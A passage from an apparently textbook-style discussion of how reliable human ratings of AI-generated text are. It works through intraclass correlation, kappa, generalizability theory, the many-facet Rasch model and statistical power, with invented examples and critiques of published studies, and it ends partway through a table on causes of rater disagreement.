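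The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between texts. It needs three quantities, which statisticians call mean squares:

- Mₜ, for texts, is the variance of the six reply means multiplied by the number of raters: 3.83.
- Mᵣ, for raters, is the variance of the three raters' means multiplied by the number of replies: 2.00.
- Mₑ measures the variation left after allowing for each reply's mean and each rater's mean: 0.13.

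With k raters and n texts, the ICC for consistency is

(Mₜ − Mₑ) / (Mₜ + (k − 1)Mₑ) = 3.70 / 4.10 = 0.90.

This version ignores Rater 3's strictness. The ICC for absolute agreement counts it as error by adding a term for raters:

(Mₜ − Mₑ) / (Mₜ + (k − 1)Mₑ + k(Mᵣ − Mₑ)/n) = 3.70 / 5.03 = 0.74.

Consistency is enough if every rater scores every text and the researcher only wants to compare systems, because a strict rater then lowers all the systems' scores equally. It isn't enough if different people score different texts. Raters 1 and 3 each put system A 1.67 points ahead of system B. If Rater 3 had scored only A's replies and Rater 1 only B's, A's lead would have been 0.67, and with the raters swapped it would have been 2.67. (The next section covers ways to estimate and remove such differences.)

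| Coefficient | Raters | Scores | Allows missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered categories | No |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered categories | No |
| Fleiss's kappa | Two or more, with equal numbers per text | Unordered categories | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Any, with a suitable measure of disagreement | Yes |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Numbers with equal steps | In some versions |

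Agreement coefficients with different names can overlap. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, notes that quadratically weighted kappa estimates the intraclass correlation.

### From one rater to an average

An ICC of 0.74 measures the reliability of a single rater's scores, but researchers usually compare averages across raters. The Spearman-Brown formula calculates the reliability of an average from one rater's reliability, which in the classical model is ρ = V_T / (V_T + V_E), where V_T and V_E are the variances of true scores and errors.

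Averaging k raters leaves the true scores alone. If the raters' errors are independent, it also divides the error variance by k, so

ρₖ = V_T / (V_T + V_E/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The unrounded ICC for absolute agreement is 0.735, so the formula gives (3 × 0.735) / (1 + 2 × 0.735) = 0.89 for three raters. The same formula raises the consistency ICC from 0.90 to 0.97, which equals the Cronbach's alpha calculated earlier from the same numbers.

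In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula on WordSim, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity of meaning. The reliability was 0.59 for one rater and 0.95 for the average of 13. They also collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair, and the averages from the two sets agreed at 0.94. The formula predicted the reliability of averages well from only two ratings per pair.

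Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, report a similar gain for a more subjective task. Five language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of what people meant in interviews with mathematics teachers. Trained raters scored 60 of these for accuracy, nuance and coherence. A single rater's reliability was 0.49 to 0.55, and averaging three raters' scores raised it to 0.74 to 0.78, about what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

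Those figures may be too favourable. Han and colleagues used a consistency version of the ICC meant for a fixed group of raters who score every text, but they had four raters, and the three who scored each text varied. If one rater was strict, the texts that person scored would have lower averages, and the consistency ICC does not count this difference as error.

Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both the reliability of a single rater's scores and the reliability of scores averaged across raters. The first shows how well the rating procedure works, and the second shows how far to trust the averages. The second can be high even when the question is vague, because averaging over enough raters makes almost any question look reliable.

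### Rare answers

Suppose two raters check 100 replies for dangerous medical advice and agree on 92. Their kappa depends heavily on how common such advice is.

| | Both say no | Only one says yes | Both say yes | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 91 | 4 + 4 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Common | 46 | 4 + 4 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In the "Rare" row, each rater says yes to five replies. Two people who each picked five replies at random would agree on about 90.5% of the 100, so 92% is barely better than chance, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16. In the "Common" row, chance agreement is only 50%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84.

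Statisticians call this the *kappa paradox*, and some prefer coefficients that are less sensitive to skew. For a yes-or-no question, Gwet's AC1 sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes answers. When q is 0.05, chance agreement is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.91.

The low kappa is still informative, because the two raters agreed on only one of the nine replies that at least one of them marked yes. For a company that wants to catch dangerous advice, 0.16 fairly reflects this disagreement and 0.91 is misleading. If the aim is to show that most replies are harmless, the 92% agreement is more relevant. Publishing the four counts lets readers judge for themselves.

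Rating scales have the same problem when most scores are near the top. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI systems, reports that human raters agreed on the vast majority of sessions for one quality, while alpha showed essentially no agreement. The study also counts how often a model rater came within one point of the average human score. When nearly every session deserves a 4 or a 5, a rater could pass this test without listening to the conversations.

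### Why 0.6 and 0.8 are arbitrary

Many authors compare their coefficient with a published scale. In a 1977 paper, Richard Landis and Gary Koch called values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect". On Klaus Krippendorff's scale, data with a coefficient below 0.67 are unusable and data with a coefficient of 0.8 or more are good. Amidei and colleagues call the choice of scale arbitrary and dependent on the task.

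For example, the same 18 invented scores gave 0.11, 0.69, 0.74, 0.90 and 0.97, depending on the coefficient and on whether it described one rater or three. These values range from "slight" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale.

The choice of texts matters as much. The single-rater ICC for absolute agreement falls from 0.74 to 0.29 when calculated on system A's three replies alone. A researcher could therefore pass a threshold by adding a few terrible replies to the test set. Small samples add uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the consistency figure of 0.90 runs from about 0.66 to 0.98, so six replies are too few to show whether the true value is above or below 0.8.

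Typical values also vary by subject. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, give ranges of 0.2 to 0.4 for judgements of toxic comments and 0.3 to 0.5 for users' satisfaction or preferences. A minimum of 0.6 would exclude most such work. Wong et al. propose repeating the ratings with another group and comparing agreement between the groups with agreement within each. To try this, they collected four million judgements of facial expressions in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. Comparing groups is more informative than applying a fixed cut-off but costs at least twice as much.

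A researcher who can't do that could start by considering what decision the scores will support. A reliability of 0.5 may be enough for comparing two systems over a thousand replies, because errors tend to cancel out, but it is poor for deciding whether a single reply is safe to send.

### Form and meaning

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of model replies on a five-point scale, with three people rating each pair. They rated overall similarity first, then meaning and form (such as layout and sentence construction) a day later. Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was 0.61 for form, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for meaning.

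Two raters were within one point of each other almost as often for meaning (81.5% of the time) as for form (84.1%), so the higher alpha for form does not show that people agree about form and disagree about meaning. The way Qiu and colleagues prepared the pairs may explain part of the gap in alpha. They left out the pairs that an automatic measure of similarity in meaning placed at either extreme, and they edited some replies to make their form more varied. Both steps would tend to raise alpha for form relative to meaning.

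### Asking the same person again

Researchers measure the stability of ratings by giving raters some of the same texts again, a method known as *test-retest*. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that only a tiny fraction of papers on language technology report using it. In the paper's experiments on four tasks, raters often changed their answers.

The gap between rating sessions has to be long enough for raters to forget their answers, or memory will make them look more stable than they are. If it is too long, they may change their minds. The three-day gap in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people compared the same pairs of replies twice, is a reasonable compromise. People who had first called a reply "much better" chose it again in 34 of 46 cases, and those who had called it "slightly better" did so in 17 of 29. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the strong preferences.

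That was a cautious choice, but the retest only weakly supports it. Seventeen out of 29 is hard to distinguish from chance, and the difference between the two groups could also be due to chance.

Qiu and colleagues also repeated some pairs with the two replies in reverse order. Raters gave exactly the same score in 19 of 24 cases for meaning and 18 of 24 for form, and no score changed by more than one point. Raters were therefore as consistent in scoring meaning, where alpha was lowest, as in scoring form. This suggests that they held steady but different views rather than guessing. However, as few as 12 other pairs separated a repeat from the original, so some raters may have remembered their answers.

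Low agreement is easier to interpret when it is known how consistently each rater scores the same text on repeat ratings. If raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, the question or the procedure probably needs work. If each rater is consistent but they still differ, clearer instructions may raise agreement only by requiring some raters to set aside their own judgement.

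### Should researchers aim for high agreement?

Amidei and colleagues argue that raters often should not be expected to agree. People differ in background knowledge, education and ideas about language, so two careful raters can hold different but equally valid opinions about whether a text is fluent or useful. In an earlier paper, *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018), Amidei, Piwek and Willis warn that trying to reduce disagreement could reward text that is further from natural human language.

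Narrowing the question can raise the agreement coefficient. Raters who disagree about "How empathetic is this reply?" would agree almost perfectly about "Does this reply contain the word 'sorry'?" But a model trained on answers to the second question would learn to apologize often, whether or not that made its replies more empathetic.

Amidei and colleagues recommend reporting a correlation alongside the agreement coefficient. Their best example is a set of 5,822 image descriptions that three experts scored from 1 to 4 for correctness. Fleiss's kappa was 0.52, below Krippendorff's standard, but gamma, a rank correlation, was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the same one was usually stricter.

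Krippendorff objects to using correlation to measure agreement. Correlation measures how well one rater's scores predict another's through some formula Y = a + bX, whereas agreement requires Y = X. Other researchers can repeat a study with new raters and get the same scores only if the raters agree.

The contrast between 0.52 and 0.98 also exaggerates how much the two measures disagree. Fleiss's kappa counts near misses as full disagreements, while gamma excludes every pair of texts that either rater scored equally. Raters 1 and 2 of the invented study have a perfect gamma of 1, although they gave two of the six replies different scores. A weighted kappa or an ICC would have been a fairer comparison.

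Defenders of agreement can also argue that tolerating disagreement may excuse bad work, since vague instructions and careless raters lower agreement too. Howcroft and Rieser's more detailed instructions raised it. Narrowing a question also doesn't always leave out part of what it was meant to measure. The three statements about empathy suggested earlier may produce more agreement than the single word, and together they still cover the definition, while the question about "sorry" does not. Deciding whether a question has become too narrow therefore requires judging its content validity, which agreement coefficients don't measure.

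Selecting raters who agree has a similar risk. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, screened 200 crowdworkers with two tests and kept 12. Eight of them then completed a task in which they judged how much information two summaries shared. Their alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 unscreened workers. But on a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between the selected workers' scores and experts' scores was only 0.03. The confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the workers may have been fairly accurate or systematically wrong, and their high agreement doesn't show which.

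### How unreliable scores hide relationships

In 1904 Charles Spearman published a formula for how much random error weakens a correlation, an effect called *attenuation*:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y).

Suppose empathy ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and a questionnaire about users' comfort has a reliability of 0.9. Even if empathy and comfort were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would be about √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.67. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.40. Researchers who found 0.40 might wrongly conclude that empathy is only weakly related to comfort.

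Dividing the observed correlation by 0.67 gives an estimate of the true correlation. This correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same people rated both empathy and comfort, a halo effect could push the observed correlation up, and the correction would inflate it further. The correction must also use the reliability of the scores analyzed, so a correlation based on three-rater averages needs the reliability of those averages.

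Qiu and colleagues found that embedding similarity, a common automatic measure of how alike two texts are, correlated at 0.42 with people's average ratings for meaning and 0.14 with those for form. Applying Spearman-Brown to the alphas gives a rough reliability of 0.60 for the meaning averages and 0.82 for the form averages, so even a perfect automatic measure could only reach correlations of about 0.77 and 0.91. Since the limit is higher for form, inconsistent raters can't explain why embedding similarity did worse there.

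The formula also shows that a model rater can agree with a person more closely than another person does, so agreement between people isn't an upper limit for the model. If two people's scores each have a reliability of 0.5, their scores will correlate at about 0.5, but an error-free measure of the same true score could correlate with either person's scores at √0.5, or about 0.71.

Comparisons with average human scores favour the model even more. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) had people and a model rate conversations for accuracy, comprehensibility and satisfaction. Using AC2, the version of Gwet's coefficient for ordered scores, it reports average agreement of 0.72 among people and 0.79 between the model and people. It concludes that the model is well aligned with human judgement. But the model was compared with combined human scores, which contain less random error than the individual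 ratings used to measure agreement among people. A fairer test would compare each person with the combined scores of the others.

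## Separating the text from the rater, and choosing how many of each

An agreement coefficient shows how much error a set of scores contains, but not where the error comes from. A researcher with unreliable empathy scores could hire more raters or collect more replies, and one may help far more than the other. Researchers can tell which by using *generalizability theory*, which divides the variance of the scores among its sources. Lee Cronbach (of Cronbach's alpha) and colleagues set out the theory in 1972.

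### Dividing the variance by source

The simplest version treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + text effect + rater effect + residual.

The overall mean of the 18 invented scores is 3.17. Reply 1 averages 1.50 points above it and Rater 3 averages 0.67 points below it, so the predicted score from Rater 3 for reply 1 is 3.17 + 1.50 − 0.67 = 4.00. Rater 3 gave it a 4, so the residual is zero. For Rater 2 and reply 3, the predicted score is 4.33 and the actual score is 5, so the residual is 0.67.

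A *generalizability study* estimates how much each of these effects varies in the larger populations that the texts and raters came from. It starts from the three mean squares used earlier for the intraclass correlation, which were 3.83 for texts, 2.00 for raters and 0.13 for what is left. The mean square for texts is too large to use directly, because reply means differ partly through residual error. Each reply mean averages three scores and each rater mean averages six, so on average

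- mean square for texts = V_residual + 3 × V_text;
- mean square for raters = V_residual + 6 × V_rater;
- remaining mean square = V_residual.

Solving these gives the *variance components*:

- V_text = (3.83 − 0.13) / 3 = 1.23;
- V_rater = (2.00 − 0.13) / 6 = 0.31;
- V_residual = 0.13.

Differences between replies therefore account for about 74% of the variance, differences in rater severity for 19%, and the residual for 8%. The residual could be a lapse of attention or Rater 2's liking for reply 3. No calculation can separate the two, because each rater scored each reply only once. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about AI benchmarks, where one answer per question isn't enough to distinguish a real strength from a lucky guess.

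The second step is a *decision study*, which uses the components to predict the reliability of designs that nobody has run. Averaging over n raters divides the rater and residual components by n. If every rater scores every reply and only the order of the replies matters, severity drops out and

reliability = V_text / (V_text + V_residual/n).

If the level of the scores matters, for example because a company will only use replies that average above 4, severity counts as error too:

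reliability = V_text / (V_text + (V_rater + V_residual)/n).

| Raters per reply | Order of replies | Level of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The rows for one and three raters repeat the intraclass correlations and Spearman-Brown results from the previous section. When only texts and raters are considered, the older formulas work just as well. The predictions are also only as accurate as the variance components behind them, and an estimate of rater variance from three people is very rough.

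### When the claim is about a system

People who read an evaluation usually care less about six particular replies than about the systems that wrote them, which could write any number of others. When the aim is to compare systems rather than rank replies, differences between system A's own replies count as error instead of signal, because the system's average rating depends partly on which of its replies happened to be sampled.

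Dividing the invented scores again, with the system as a further source, gives three components that affect the comparison. Differences between replies by the same system contribute 0.222. Raters who favour one system more than other raters do contribute 0.037 (Rater 2 puts A ahead by 2.33 points, and the other two by 1.67). The residual is 0.111. If r raters all score t replies from each system, the standard error of the gap between the systems is

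SE = √[2 × (0.222/t + 0.037/r + 0.111/(t × r))].

The standard error is the typical distance between the observed gap and the gap we would see with unlimited replies and raters. The formula multiplies by 2 because both systems' averages contain error. In the invented study, the standard error is 0.44 and the observed gap is 1.89, more than four times as large. A would therefore probably still lead with a new set of replies and raters, although the true gap could easily be one point or nearly three.

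| Raters | Replies per system | Total ratings | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 3 | 60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 10 | 60 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 10 | 600 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 100 | 600 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 30 | 600 | 0.15 |

With a total of 60 ratings, using more replies reduces the standard error much more than using more raters. But with three raters the standard error cannot fall below 0.16, however many replies they read, because those three people may happen to like system A more than most people would. With a total of 600 ratings, having ten raters read 30 replies per system gives a slightly smaller standard error than having three raters read 100 per system.

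The component for replies, 0.222, combines several sources of variation. Some *prompts*, meaning the messages that a system answers, are easier to answer well than others. Systems may also differ in which prompts they answer well. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a system can answer a prompt well once and poorly the next time. Stanford AIMS Lab adds the format of the prompt, since changing the template can change which of two models does better.

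A researcher can design a study to separate these sources. If both systems answer the same prompts, as in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, the difficulty of the prompts affects both equally and cancels out. Generating several replies to each prompt then separates a system's strengths and weaknesses from luck. With p prompts and g replies to each, the error that replies add to a system's average is

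V_system×prompt / p + V_generation / (p × g).

Adding prompts reduces both the error from the choice of prompts and the error from chance variation between replies to the same prompt, while adding replies per prompt reduces only the second. If raters have time to read 100 replies per system, 100 prompts with one reply each are at least as good as 20 prompts with five. Repeated replies are still useful if good prompts are scarce, or if the variation between replies is itself of interest. For example, a company that finds one dangerous reply will want to know how often the same prompt produces another.

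Published examples with human ratings of generated text are hard to find. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, describes a design with prompts and repeated generations as sources of variation. But it counts brand mentions instead of collecting ratings, and its reported variance components come from a simpler model that doesn't separate prompts from repeated generations.

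*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports a decision study of human raters, though for essays that people wrote. To reach the target reliability, each writer needed to answer at least four prompts of each type with one rater, or two with two raters. Both designs require four ratings per writer for each essay type. A school might prefer two raters because students take a long time to write another essay. A language model writes another reply almost for free, so a researcher studying generated text would have more reason to use one rater and more prompts, provided the result doesn't depend on that rater's taste.

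### When raters score different texts

The calculations above assume that every rater scores every reply. Raters don't have time for that in a large study, and how researchers divide the work among them can change the result. In the example from the previous section, if only Rater 3 scores system A and only Rater 1 scores system B, the gap between the systems shrinks from 1.89 to 0.67. Collecting more replies in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

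No statistical method can fix this, because more than one explanation fits the data. The scores would be exactly the same whether Rater 3 is one point stricter than Rater 1 and the true gap is 1.67, or the two raters are equally strict and the true gap is 0.67.

Having the raters score some of the same replies solves the problem. Suppose Rater 1 also scores reply 1 and gives it a 5, while Rater 3 gave it a 4. This suggests that Rater 3 is one point stricter. Adding a point to all of Rater 3's scores raises the gap to 1.67, the same gap that Rater 1 would have found by scoring all six replies. But a single shared reply is an unreliable basis for an adjustment. Raters 2 and 3 differ by two points on reply 3 and agree on reply 6, so an adjustment based on either reply alone would be one point off their average difference.

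Assigning replies to raters at random also helps. With enough raters, the strict ones then score both systems about equally often, so differences in strictness still add noise to the comparison but no longer favour one system.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational testing has a standard way to make such adjustments for many raters at once. The *many-facet Rasch model* extends work by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and each source of variation, such as the rater or the item, is a facet. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use this version:

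log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that rater j, answering item i about text n, gives a score of k instead of the score just below it. On the right side:

- θₙ is the quality of the text. Better texts are more likely to get the higher score.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of the item. Replies may express concern more often than they connect a feeling to its cause, so a statement about the second would be harder to agree with.
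- ρⱼ is the rater's severity. A stricter rater has a larger value.
- τⱼₖ is a *threshold*, which shows how reluctant rater j is to move from a score of k − 1 to a score of k. Some versions of the model use the same thresholds for all raters.

Suppose a study has one item with a difficulty of 0, and the four thresholds between scores of 1 and 5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A reply with a quality of 1 would get an average score of 3.87 from a rater with a severity of 0, and 3.00 from a rater with a severity of 1. For an excellent reply with a quality of 4, the two averages would be 4.92 and 4.79. The stricter rater lowers the first reply's average by 0.87 points but the second's by only 0.13, because even strict raters give mostly 5s to excellent replies. Adding a fixed number of points to the strict rater's scores therefore can't correct both averages.

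The thresholds also reveal raters who stick to the middle of the scale, a habit called *centrality*. Their thresholds are far apart, so a text has to be very good or very bad to get an extreme score. (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe these raters' thresholds as closely spaced in one sentence and use wide spacing as the sign of centrality soon after. The equation supports the second description.)

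A computer program looks for the values of these terms that best explain the scores. This works only if shared texts connect every rater to every other, directly or through a chain of other raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five ratings per text but warn that this is not sufficient. If ten raters score one half of the texts and ten others score the other half, each text has ten ratings, but no shared text connects the two groups.

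The model also assumes that all the items measure one underlying quality. It assumes that a rater's scores for a text are unrelated after accounting for the text, the items and the rater's severity. A halo effect violates this assumption. Finally, the model assumes that a rater is equally strict with every text. If Rater 3 were strict only with system A's style, no single value of ρ would describe Rater 3 correctly.

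The model measures each rater's severity only relative to the other raters, so it can't detect when all of them are too lenient. It also removes differences in strictness from the scores, which would hide the possibility, raised earlier, that Rater 3 has a more demanding definition of empathy.

### Reranking OpenAI's summaries

Companies that score essays for large exams train their raters thoroughly, and some research has found few large rater effects among these raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish argue that the people who rate AI output often work in smaller, less trained groups, where a few unusual raters can distort the results more.

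They tested this with 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had released from a study of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 articles from 1 to 7 on four items, covering content, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of language models, human-written reference summaries, and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article.

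Among the 371 summaries scored by at least two raters, quadratically weighted kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for content and 0.50 for accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute these low values to skewed scores, because most raters gave a 7 very often. Skew can't be the whole explanation, because 22.6% of the paired accuracy scores differed by more than one point, which is a lot when most summaries get the top score.

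Raters differed in estimated severity, with three consistently lenient and three mostly strict. One of the strict raters, Rater 10, also stood out for keeping to the middle of the scale. The researchers suggest using such estimates to decide who needs more training, for example by flagging the most extreme 5% on each measure. A percentage rule flags someone however similar the raters are, so a project would also need to check whether the differences are large enough to matter.

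Correcting for the raters changed the ranking of the models. T5, with 11 billion parameters, had the highest average score, followed by a model trained on reference summaries of news articles. A 6.7-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, in the form of people's choices between pairs of summaries, came third. In the many-facet Rasch analysis, this third model and a smaller one also trained on human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human reference summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that strict raters, including Rater 10, had scored the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

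There are several reasons to doubt the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater would have lowered every source's average by a similar amount, and severity should have had little effect on the order. A simpler Rasch-type model with no rater terms had also already moved the larger feedback model from third place to second, so part of the change did not depend on correcting for raters.

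The researchers fitted the model separately for each of the 19 sources because they could not estimate a single model with the source as another facet. Each fit has its own zero point, so quality estimates from different fits are comparable only if the zero points are linked, and the paper doesn't describe such a step. Fitting separately also left little data for estimating each rater's severity and thresholds, with an average of about 330 ratings per source, or 22 per rater within a source. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish acknowledge that many of the centrality estimates may be noisy.

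The scale had only four items, and one asked for overall quality, which the instructions said could include the other three. The researchers checked the statistical model's assumptions and found approximate support for a single underlying quality, with an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.85, but a halo effect would produce the same result. They call the study a "proof-of-concept rather than a definitive measurement analysis", which seems right. It is good evidence that the choice of analysis can change which model looks best, but weak evidence that the two models wrote better summaries than people did.

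### Eight raters, 1,600 summaries

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied the model to denser data. They used 1,600 of the SummEval summaries, from 16 systems, rated by five crowdworkers as well as the three experts. They fitted one model to all the human ratings, with the same thresholds for every rater, so the estimates for all 16 systems are on the same scale.

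The *separation reliability* of the human ratings, which is the share of the spread in estimated quality that reflects real differences between summaries instead of estimation error, was 0.859. This may be too high, because the model treats a rater's four scores for a summary as independent evidence, and the SummEval experts barely distinguished coherence from relevance. The model predicted individual scores much less reliably, with a typical error (root mean square) of 0.89 points on a five-point scale, even after allowing for the summary, the rater and the quality being rated.

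Cong and colleagues used these misses to find where ratings remain unpredictable. They called a summary hard to judge on a quality if the average distance between raters' scores and the model's predictions was above the overall median. By this definition, 57% of summaries were hard for people to judge on coherence, compared with 51% on consistency, 49% on fluency and 43% on relevance. Summaries that reworded the article were hard more often (54%) than those that copied sentences from it (39%). A large miss may mean that raters disagreed about a summary or that the model left something out. To check for such an omission, they added a term that let raters be strict on one quality and lenient on another. Separately, they excluded raters whose scores fitted the model badly. Neither check changed their main conclusion, which was about differences between human and model raters.

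Another check suggests that correcting for severity does not make all raters interchangeable. Quality estimates from the larger model raters correlated at 0.69 with those from the three experts, but at only 0.41 with those from all eight people. Adding the crowdworkers evidently changed the order of the summaries, not just the level of the scores.

### Statistical power

A study's *power* is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for at least 80%. Card and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, showed that typical human evaluations fell well short of this. They collected 117 comparisons between a new model and an older one from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. Of these comparisons, 69% used 100 texts or fewer, and 57% of the experiments had three ratings per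 text. In about a third, it was unclear how many ratings each text had received.

To estimate power, Card and colleagues simulated studies thousands of times and counted how often the difference came out significant. They used several large sets of ratings of generated text to estimate how much scores vary between texts, between raters, and in how raters respond to each model. With the variation typical of most of those datasets, three raters and 100 texts were too few unless the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even with less variation, detecting a difference of 0.2 points on a five-point scale would take ten or more ratings for each of 100 texts.

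The models in those datasets are now old, but differences between good systems are still often small. In the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, the models' replies scored 0.43 to 0.49 points higher than the human ones. A study with three raters and 100 texts could easily have missed that difference, but their study was much larger.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. In the earlier table, three raters and 100 replies per system give a standard error of 0.17, so a gap has to exceed about 0.34 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true gap is 0.1, every significant result will either overstate the gap more than threefold or favour the wrong system.

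### More raters or more texts

Later research has concentrated on how to divide a fixed number of ratings among texts. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between two models that label texts. For each text, the simulation drew a set of human labels. Model A's labels came from the same distribution as the human labels, while Model B's came from that distribution mixed with random noise. The researchers varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per text from 1 to 500, and looked for the design that needed the fewest ratings to reliably identify A as the better model.

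The best design depended on the measure used to score the models. One measure compared each model's most common label for a text with the majority label from people. Another compared the full spread of labels. If 60% of people call a comment toxic, a model that always calls it toxic does perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second. The table shows the smallest total number of ratings that gave a significant result when 30% of model B's distribution was noise, and the best number of ratings per text for that total.

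| Texts in the original data | Majority label: total ratings | Per text | Spread of opinion: total ratings | Per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media comments, toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot conversations, safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Comments, offensiveness across 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, change of job | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

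For majority labels, collecting one or two ratings for each of many texts was usually best. The exception was the last question, which had 12 possible answers, so a majority was hard to establish. For the spread of opinion, the best designs had dozens or hundreds of ratings per text. Korn and Welty (2026), two of the researchers, advise in *Building better AI benchmarks* that three to five raters per text are often too few, that more than ten are often necessary, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

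That advice needs some caution. The best designs for the spread of opinion used only about six to eight texts (the table's totals divided by the ratings per text), and in the last row only one. So few texts can be enough in the simulation because model B is worse in the same random way on every text. Real systems handle some inputs better than others, so one reply isn't enough to judge a chatbot. The advice also depends on the use of significance tests. When Pandita and colleagues instead looked for the narrowest confidence intervals, with the same totals and measure of spread, the best number of ratings per text was between one and eight.

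In a related study with numerical ratings, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) were less optimistic about the number of ratings needed. With 1,000 texts, researchers needed at least 25 ratings per text, or 25,000 in total, to detect the difference between two models by their average distance from human scores. That is far more than most studies collect. The two papers' totals can't be compared directly because they used different measures and amounts of noise, but smaller differences between models always require more ratings.

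The best design again depended on the measure. Adding texts helped most when Homan and colleagues compared two models on simulated data by counting the texts on which one came closer to the human scores than the other. If one model's error on a text is 0.10 and the other's is 0.12, a small change in the first usually doesn't change which model is closer, so extra ratings of that text add little. When they averaged each model's errors instead, every small change affected the result, and extra ratings per text were more useful.

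Both studies treated each rating as if it came from a different person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), by much the same team, dropped this assumption. The team repeatedly resampled real ratings, either tracking or ignoring who gave each one. In the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, the number of ratings needed to compare models by majority label rose from 500 to 2,500 when the samples kept each rater's labels together. For another measure, the best number of ratings per comment rose from 9 to 20. A strict rater affects all 20 comments in a batch, so those labels contain less independent information than 20 labels from different people.

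The follow-up also casts doubt on the simple rule for majority labels. One rating per text was still best for the toxic comments. For the chatbot conversations, however, the best design had 40 ratings per text and 5,000 in total, where the earlier simulation had found one rating per text and 1,000 in total. When the researchers kept track of raters and lowered the noise in model B from 30% to 20%, they found no design that worked for the conversations, even with 50,000 ratings.

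Those conversations are the only generated text in *Forest vs Tree*, and people wrote most of the texts in the other two studies as well. In all three, the models being compared labeled texts instead of writing them. A researcher comparing the empathy of two chatbots therefore can't use any of these tables to choose the number of raters. Homan and colleagues suggest adapting their method by removing the human reference labels and simulating the ratings that each system's texts receive, which is close to what Card and colleagues did in 2020.

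In practice, researchers can run a pilot with several raters scoring the same replies from both systems, then use the estimated variance components to simulate the full study with different numbers of raters, prompts and replies. They can skip part of the pilot if someone has already published similar ratings with an anonymous code for each rater. Many public datasets leave out those codes, which makes it impossible to estimate how much the raters differ.

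## What disagreement means and whose ratings count

Rater 2 of the invented study gave reply 3 a 5 for empathy, and Rater 3 gave it a 3. Variance components show how much raters differ, but not why these two did. One of them may have been careless, or had no opinion, or formed an opinion on the spot that would have been different an hour later. They may have understood "empathetic" differently, or they may simply have different tastes. The researcher's response should depend on the cause, because removing a rater's scores improves the data if the rater was careless but hides a real difference of opinion if the rater was thoughtful.

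### Five causes and how to tell them apart

| Cause | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The rater also gets obvious cases wrong, such as a reply shown under the wrong message | Exclude the scores under a rule set in advance, or shorten the task |
| No opinion | The rater handles obvious cases well but scores the same reply very differently on another day | Offer a "don't know" option, or drop the question |
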